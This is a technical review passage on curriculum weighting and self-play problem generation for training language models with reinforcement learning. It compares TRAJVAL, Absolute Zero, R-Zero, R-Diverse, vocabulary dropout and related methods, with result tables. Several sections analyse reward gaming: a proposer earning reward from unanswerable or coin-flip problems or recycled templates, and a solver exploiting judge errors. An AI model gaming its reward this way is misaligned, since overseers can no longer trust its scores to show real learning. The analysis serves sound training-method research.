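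In the main experiments, the models trained on 17,398 mathematics problems or 4,998 logic problems. The table gives peak test accuracy, averaged over two runs. TRAJVAL can also multiply the weights that an online scheduler assigns, and the last column shows the result with BOTS.

| Problems and model | Uniform sampling | TRAJVAL | BOTS | BOTS with TRAJVAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen3-1.7B | 39.67% | 41.05% | 40.42% | 40.81% |
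| Mathematics, Qwen3-4B | 50.60% | 51.90% | 50.76% | 51.78% |
| Logic, Qwen3-1.7B | 18.26% | 19.04% | 18.62% | 18.66% |
| Logic, Qwen3-4B | 20.52% | 22.60% | 22.16% | 22.32% |

TRAJVAL beat uniform sampling by 0.8 to 2.1 points and matched its best accuracy in 40% to 74% as many steps. Zhou and colleagues emphasise that adding TRAJVAL to BOTS improved BOTS every time. But TRAJVAL alone did better than the combination in all four comparisons, so updating the success rates during training did not improve on the fixed weights.

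These differences are not large compared with the variation between experiments. With the same settings, the smaller model scored 41.05% in mathematics in the main comparison and 40.35% in a test of the method's constants. A probe set of 256 problems gave no gain in mathematics, and one of 1,024 gave less than half the gain of the standard 512.

The gain term also improved accuracy less than one would expect from the argument for it. A version that used only the early success rate reached 40.84% accuracy on mathematics, achieving about 85% of the full score's improvement over uniform sampling, and matched the full score on logic. The full score had a clearer advantage in speed on mathematics, where it needed 66% as many steps as uniform sampling, compared with 86% for the simpler version.

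The probe uses only 3% of the pool, so Zhou and colleagues describe its compute as small, but the model goes through that 3% twenty times. If it writes 16 answers per problem each time, as in the main run, the probe takes about 164,000 answers, compared with about 278,000 for the main mathematics run, which goes through the whole pool once. Reaching uniform sampling's best accuracy in 66% of the steps saves at most 96,000 answers, so the probe uses more answers than it saves in a single run. It could save answers overall if several runs share the scores. Zhou and colleagues found that the ranking of problems was already close to its final form after 14 epochs, so a shorter probe might be enough.

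### What fixed weights leave out

Zhou and colleagues define learnability for a particular model, algorithm, reward and training budget, so it can change with any of these. Scores from other models still helped Qwen3-4B, which reached 51.80% with scores from Qwen3-1.7B and 51.29% with scores from Llama-3.2-3B, compared with 51.90% with its own. *CircuitLens* (2026), which selects problems using signals from inside the model, found a stronger dependence on model size. A model with seven billion parameters learned more from unfamiliar problems, but these were too hard for one with 1.5 billion, which learned more from familiar problems.

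The scores also go out of date within a run. Li and colleagues found that only 21% of the problems that began at medium difficulty were still medium at the end, although the ranking of problems by difficulty changed much less. This may explain why, in their experiments, a fixed easy-to-hard order based on the untrained model's success rates reached 65.2% and beat the method that kept choosing medium problems.

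Weighting can also narrow the range of problems the model practises. TRAJVAL guards against this with a minimum weight of 0.05, which keeps every problem in training, including those with no measured gain. But it does not measure novelty, so the problems it favours can all be of one kind. In the table of six tasks, B gets nearly a third of the practice even though it is a minor variation on A. TSC has the same weakness, since it took 89% of its problems from three difficulty bins and did not control the mix of topics.

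Liang and colleagues ranked nine configurations on a set of benchmarks that was mostly mathematics, and again on a balanced set that included logic. The two rankings had a correlation of −0.33, so a method that looks good on mathematics may do so at the expense of other subjects, which a narrow set of benchmarks can hide.

Weighting cannot help once the pool contains too few mixed problems. Foster and colleagues came close to this point on GSM8K, where they had to search twice as many candidates late in training. In *Frontier Learning*, Faro, Bogunovic and colleagues (2026) argue that any fixed pool eventually runs out of mixed problems as the model improves, and their method generates new problems during training.

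## Language models that invent their own problems, 2025 and 2026

Since 2025, several groups have had a language model write new problems during training instead of drawing on a fixed pool. This proposer earns a reward that depends on how often the solver solves them. The proposer can write harder problems as the solver improves, so in principle the supply never ends, but the gains often faded after a few rounds, partly because the proposer kept returning to the same kinds of problem.

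### Two rewards for difficulty

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained a single model in both roles on short Python programs. Each problem combines a program, an input and the output that the program returns, and hides one of the three:

- In deduction, the solver predicts the output from the program and the input.
- In abduction, it finds an input that produces a given output.
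- In induction, it writes a program from half of a set of input-output pairs and a short description, and the program must also work on the other half.

The proposer doesn't have to supply the answer, because the system gets it by running the program. Before accepting a program, the system checks that it runs without errors, returns a value, uses no software packages from a list of risky ones, and gives the same output in two runs. The proposer receives a penalty for an invalid proposal.

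The solver then attempts the problem several times. The proposer's reward is the failure rate, 1 − p, except that it is zero if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. With n attempts, the reward averages

(1 − p) − (1 − p)ⁿ

With ten attempts, the proposer's expected reward is highest for problems that the solver has only about a 23% chance of solving on each attempt. Zhao and colleagues call this a learnability reward and intend it to reflect how much the solver would improve, but the formula does not measure improvement.

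Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, applied the idea to mathematics problems in ordinary language, where no program supplies the answer. They start the proposer and the solver as two copies of the same model. The solver answers each problem ten times, and its most common answer stands in for the correct one. If s is the share of attempts that give this answer, the proposer earns

1 − 2|s − ½|

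minus a penalty for repetition. The reward is 1 when half the attempts agree and 0 when they all do.

The table applies both rewards to the six tasks from the first section, using ten attempts for Absolute Zero and substituting the success rate for s in R-Zero.

| Task | Success rate | Absolute Zero | R-Zero, before the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Collect wood | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| B. Collect five pieces of wood | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
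| C. Make a stone pickaxe | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| D. Collect wood, then place a table | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| E. Find a diamond | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F. Guess a hidden coin flip | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |

Absolute Zero's reward ranks C highest, as regret would if E were out of reach. R-Zero's reward ranks the coin flip highest, as p(1−p) does. Absolute Zero's test for repeatable output gives only limited protection against coin flips. A program that returned a random bit would give the same output on both runs half the time, and so pass the test, unless the list of banned packages had already excluded it.

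R-Zero is more exposed to unanswerable questions because it has no outside source of answers. If the proposer writes a yes-or-no question with no correct answer and the solver guesses ten times, the more common answer gets 6.2 votes on average, which earns the proposer a reward of about 0.75. R-Zero trains the solver only on problems for which three to seven of the ten answers agree, but this question would pass that filter 89% of the time.

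### Early gains and a later decline

In its main test, Absolute Zero raised the average score of a version of Qwen2.5-7B specialised for programming from 40.2 to 50.4 on coding and mathematics benchmarks. The best of ten models that other groups trained on human-selected problems, starting from variants of the same model, scored 48.6. The result is stronger for coding than for mathematics, where three of those ten scored higher. On Llama-3.1-8B, training on self-invented problems raised the average from 16.0 to 19.2, while training on curated mathematics problems raised it to 20.5.

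Absolute Zero (Zhao et al.) trains the proposer and solver together, while R-Zero alternates between them. In each round of R-Zero, the proposer trains against a frozen solver and then writes 8,000 problems. The solver trains on the problems that pass a filter and earns a reward of 1 when its answer matches the majority of its own earlier answers. On Qwen3-4B, three rounds raised the average over seven mathematics benchmarks from 42.6 to 49.1. In the same comparison, Absolute Zero reached 46.4, and a solver trained on problems from an untrained proposer reached 45.0.

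Qwen3-4B scored 48.1 after the first round, 48.4 after the second and 49.1 after the third, but its score fell to 46.5 after the fourth. A smaller model with 0.6 billion parameters peaked after one round. Stopping early and then training on human-labelled problems gave the 4B model 2.4 points more than training on the labelled problems alone.

Wrong answers may explain part of the decline. Huang and colleagues checked the solver's majority answers against GPT-4o's, which they treated as correct, and found that 79% were right in the first round but only 63% in the third. By then, the solver was being rewarded for a wrong answer on more than a third of the problems. The problems also became harder. The solver from the first round got 59% of first-round problems right but only 47% of third-round ones.

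### How a proposer can recycle problems

Neither difficulty reward includes a term for what the solver has already practised, so if the proposer finds one template that the solver completes half the time, it can change the numbers and earn the full difficulty reward again. GRPO and similar algorithms strengthen whatever earns reward, so the proposer tends to settle on a few such templates.

Absolute Zero discourages repetition only through instructions in its prompt, which shows the proposer a few earlier problems and tells it to write something different. A repeated problem earns as much reward as a new one. R-Zero penalizes repetition by grouping problems in a batch that have similar wording and subtracting from each problem's reward the fraction of the batch in its group. It measures similarity with BLEU, which is based on shared short word sequences. If all the problems in a batch share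 one template and similar wording, the penalty cancels the whole reward.

A proposer that rotates among four templates loses only a quarter of a point per problem to the penalty, so it can still earn up to 0.75. It can lose even less by changing the story, because a puzzle about chickens and rabbits and one about cars and wheels can share few words and need the same pair of equations. The penalty also applies only within a round, so the proposer can reuse a template in the next round without losing any more. Even so, removing the penalty lowered the 4B model's score from 49.1 to 45.8, erasing about half of its gain.

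### Comparing the skills that problems require

Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*, identified both weaknesses in R-Zero's penalty and changed how it compares problems. They keep R-Zero's loop and add a memory of problems from every earlier round. The comparison has three steps:

1. A programming model turns each problem into a short Python function that would solve it, with generic variables in place of things like apples or rabbits.
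2. A second model turns the function into a list of numbers, called an embedding.
3. The cosine of the angle between two embeddings gives the similarity of the two problems. It is 1 when they point in the same direction.

They use these similarities in R-Zero's penalty within a batch and in a new penalty for resembling the memory:

½ × max(0, highest similarity − 0.5) + ½ × max(0, average similarity − 0.25)

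The highest similarity detects a near-copy of one earlier problem, much like novelty search's distance to nearest neighbours with a single neighbour. The average similarity over the whole memory discourages problems of a common type, even when none is a close copy. A problem with a highest similarity of 0.9 and an average of 0.45 loses 0.3. This is a heavy penalty because Li and colleagues halve the difficulty reward, so its maximum is 0.5.

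To limit forgetting, the solver takes 30% of its training problems from the memory. The table compares the resulting mathematics averages with R-Zero's.

| Model and method | Untrained | After three rounds | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, R-Zero | 42.6 | 49.1 | 42.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, R-Diverse | 42.6 | 50.7 | 52.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, R-Zero | 49.2 | 54.7 | 53.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, R-Diverse | 49.2 | 55.4 | 56.5 |

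After three rounds, R-Diverse has a modest lead over R-Zero, at 1.6 and 0.7 points. The gap widens later, as R-Zero declines and R-Diverse keeps improving. On the smaller model, R-Zero loses nearly all its gains.

Li and colleagues also removed parts of the method from the 4B version. The final score fell by 3.0 points without the memory, 2.1 without the comparison of skills, and 1.4 without the practice on old problems. Removing either the highest-similarity term or the average term lowered the score by about 2 points, but removing both lowered it by only 2.7, so the two terms overlap.

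GPT-4o judged whether each new problem was equivalent to any of its three nearest predecessors. Over the run, the share of repeats rose from 71% to 84% for R-Zero and fell from 59% to 53% for R-Diverse. R-Diverse's penalties therefore reduced repetition, but by this measure more than half of its new problems still repeated old ones. Difficulty stayed steady under the penalties, with the solver getting 47% to 51% of each new round's problems right before training on them.

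The comparison works only for problems that a program can solve. It also depends on the programming model writing similar functions for similar problems, although Li and colleagues argue that even an imperfect function usually keeps the structure of the solution.

### When the collapse happens

*Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (Dineen, RRV and colleagues, 2026) followed R-Zero's proposer through five rounds and found that nearly all of the collapse happened between the first round and the second. The solver's average success rate on newly written problems rose from 0.50 to 0.86 with the 4B models and from 0.71 to 0.92 with the 8B models. Both later averages are well above 0.7, the limit for admitting a problem to training, so most of the new problems were too easy to use. Huang and colleagues had reported that the problems got harder, but they measured only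 those that passed the filter.

The Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct types of problem a set contains, stopped changing just as early. So did epiplexity, an estimate of how much learnable information the problems hold. But the overlap in wording and the share of problems far from every earlier one in a text embedding stayed flat throughout, so those two measures alone would not have revealed the collapse. R-Zero's repetition penalty was active the whole time.

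Dineen and colleagues' remedy, vocabulary dropout, restricts the words the proposer can use. A language model writes by choosing one token (a word or part of a word) at a time from a fixed vocabulary. For each batch, vocabulary dropout bans a random 15% or 25% of the tokens, except those needed for formatting. The proposer can't rely on a particular phrase, because some of the phrase's tokens may be banned, or on a fixed substitute, because the banned set changes with every batch. The ban applies both while the proposer trains and while it writes problems for the solver. They compare it to the rules of a game, which limit the moves a player can make.

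With a quarter of the tokens banned, the proposer's problems became more varied by every measure, for both model sizes:

- The overlap in wording was about half as large.
- The Vendi score was higher by about 15 types of problem.
- The share of problems far from all earlier ones was 1.5 to 2 times as high.
- Epiplexity was about 35% higher.

Some of this variety could have come from badly posed problems, since the ban lowered the accuracy of the proposer's own answers by about 7%. Dineen and colleagues therefore had GPT-4.1-mini pick out the well-posed problems in the last round. Among these, the Vendi score was still higher with the ban, by 11.4 for the 4B models and 7.5 for the 8B ones.

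The effect on the solver was less consistent. The table shows the average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks after five rounds, over three runs.

| Proposer's vocabulary | 4B solver | 8B solver |
|---|---|---|
| Solver before training | 30.1% | 38.9% |
| Nothing banned | 38.3% | 39.4% |
| 15% banned | 39.3% | 41.1% |
| 25% banned | 36.5% | 43.8% |

The 25% ban made the 4B proposer's problems more varied and its solver worse, so greater diversity is not enough to improve a solver. Dineen and colleagues suggest that a small model has fewer alternative ways to express a problem and copes badly when it loses too many tokens. The ban also lowered the average by 1.4 points when an 8B proposer wrote problems for a 4B solver.

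The 8B solver's 4.4-point gain was uneven across benchmarks. Accuracy rose by 10.9 points on one set of competition problems, where the version without the ban had a standard error of 7.7, and fell by 1.8 points on MATH. Without the ban, five rounds of self-play had improved the 8B solver by only half a point, so a better curriculum had a lot of room to help.

To test the problems separately from the training loop, Dineen and colleagues took the last round's problems from the 8B runs, kept only those whose answers GPT-5-mini confirmed, and trained a new 4B model on each set. The model trained on problems from the run with the 25% ban reached 41.3%, compared with 38.2% for the one trained on problems from the unbanned run. So the ban produced better problems, and the gain did not depend on the solver's majority vote. Variety may not fully explain the gain, because the ban also left the 8B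 solver with about twice as many correct problems, 325 against 163 by GPT-4.1-mini's count. For the 4B solver, the counts were about equal, at 269 and 275, and the ban didn't help.

### Changing skills and changing tasks

R-Diverse and vocabulary dropout discourage repetition in a proposer that is otherwise free to write what it likes. Two other systems organise the invention of tasks so that variety is part of the procedure. Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Self-Play*, give the proposer a library of skills. In their system, a skill is a written package with rules for constructing one type of task, hints, examples and code that checks whether a task is valid. Each round works as follows:

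1. The proposer writes some tasks from skills in the library and others with no skill to guide it. The system picks skills that have recently produced good tasks, with a bonus for those it has rarely tried.
2. Each task comes with a hidden reference answer or test. A valid task earns 1 − 2|p − ½|, and an invalid one earns nothing.
3. The solver trains on the highest-scoring tasks, half from each group in the tool-use experiments.
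4. A language model turns high-scoring unguided tasks into new skills, and the system rejects any whose text is too similar to an existing skill.
5. The system repairs skills that led to invalid tasks and retires those whose tasks have become too easy or too hard to score well.

The check for near-duplicates applies to skills, so two tasks from the same skill can still resemble each other. Retiring each skill from the library once the solver has mastered it limits this repetition.

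One validity check also limits difficulty. In the tool-use experiments, the solver's most common answer has to match the reference answer. This removes many tasks with a wrong reference, but it also removes correct tasks on which the solver usually makes the same mistake. A task like C, with a success rate of 0.15, would pass only if no single wrong answer were more common than the correct one. In the logic puzzle experiments, a program checks the answers instead.

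Huang and colleagues tested the system on five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using tasks that require calling software tools correctly. Qwen3-4B improved from 60.2% to 66.7%, compared with 64.1% for self-play without skills. Ministral-3-8B gained the most, 42.9 points, but it gained almost nothing without skills because it could not write valid tasks by itself. Its improvement therefore reflects learning the required format more than variety. On logic puzzles, no model could start the loop without skills, and with them the gains ranged from 1.0 to 12.0 points.

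In tests on Qwen3-4B, freezing the library lowered the score by 2.3 points and choosing skills at random lowered it by 1.9. Basing every task on a skill also gave worse results than mixing in unguided tasks. The solver's success rate averaged about 0.57 on skill-based tasks, 0.75 on unguided ones and 0.70 in self-play without skills. So the proposer drifted towards easy tasks without guidance, as Dineen and colleagues also found in mathematics.

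In *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (Dai, Meinardus and colleagues, 2026), a large language model writes tasks for a population of smaller models. It bases each new task on an existing parent task, and the average success rate on the parent determines whether the new one should be harder, easier or different in kind. A judge model then compares the new task with its three nearest neighbours in an archive of all earlier tasks, much like the second check in OMNI-EPIC, and rejects it if it isn't new enough. If no model solves a task, its parent replaces it.

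This system evolves its smaller models by merging them, without reinforcement learning. It combines the weights of two parent models, adds small random changes, and keeps models that solve different tasks from one another. Merging mostly recombines skills the original models already had, so the results are evidence more about the tasks than about learning.

Three expert reviewers rated 47 of the invented tasks and judged 97.8% of them correct. They judged 68.9% unlike standard benchmarks, compared with 10.2% of 49 benchmark tasks. Together, eight models evolved on tasks that changed during the run solved on average 3.6 percentage points more benchmark questions than eight evolved on a fixed set of invented tasks. Removing only the novelty check had an effect of about one point or less.

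These figures count a question as solved if any model in the group solves it. Variety among the models helped less when the group had to settle on one answer without knowing which model was right. In that case, eight evolved models beat eight attempts by one ordinary model by 1.05 points on average.

### Tasks without automatic checking

All of these systems need a way to mark answers, and most work has stayed in subjects where this is easy. *LongZero* (2026) lists games and software agents among the extensions of self-invented problems, and both usually provide a signal of whether an attempt succeeded. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) surveyed the literature in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* and found few studies of tasks that a program cannot check, such as creative writing or proposing scientific hypotheses. They argue that difficulty has no clear definition for such tasks. Without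 a success rate, the proposer has no measure of whether a task is trivial or impossible for the solver, so it may swing between the two.

Agreement between answers can't replace the success rate when a task has no single right answer. Ten good poems on the same subject will all be different, so each "answer" appears only once in ten attempts. R-Zero's formula would give every such prompt, easy or hard, a reward of 0.2, and the filter would discard them all. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that R-Zero depends on answers that are objectively right or wrong.

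Another option is to have a language model judge whether each answer succeeds. But a judge that passed answers at random would, like a coin flip, give every task a success rate of 0.5, which earns the highest possible reward. A proposer could then earn high rewards by finding tasks on which the judge is inconsistent, even if the solver has nothing to learn from them.

Yu and colleagues tested how easily style misleads such judges. They collected 150 examples in which length, formatting or a confident tone could make the worse answer look better, and tried nine models as judges. Average accuracy ranged from 0.36 to 0.54, so most judges did no better than guessing. When the judges were given a rubric, an explicit list of criteria, average accuracy rose to between 0.64 and 0.84, but even the best judge still picked the wrong answer about one time in six. The solver can learn to exploit such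 errors, which also distort the proposer's estimate of difficulty.

Variety is also harder to maintain. Yu and colleagues had several leading models write 1,000 requests each without examples, and the highest Vendi score was 12.0. When the prompts drew on a set of 175 human-selected instructions, the score was 29.1, higher than the set's own 20.0. Showing a proposer a wide range of examples may therefore be a simple way to broaden what it writes, though Yu and colleagues trained neither a proposer nor a solver in this experiment.

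*G-Zero* (2026) extends self-play to open-ended writing, and *J-Zero* (2026) trains a judge alongside the proposer and solver, using pairs of answers whose ranking is set in advance. Training them together lets the judge adapt as the solver's answers change. But *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* warns that solvers, task generators and judges can adapt to one another while performance by independent standards stagnates or declines. A success rate of 0.5 would then show that the three models were well matched, even if the solver had stopped improving at anything else.
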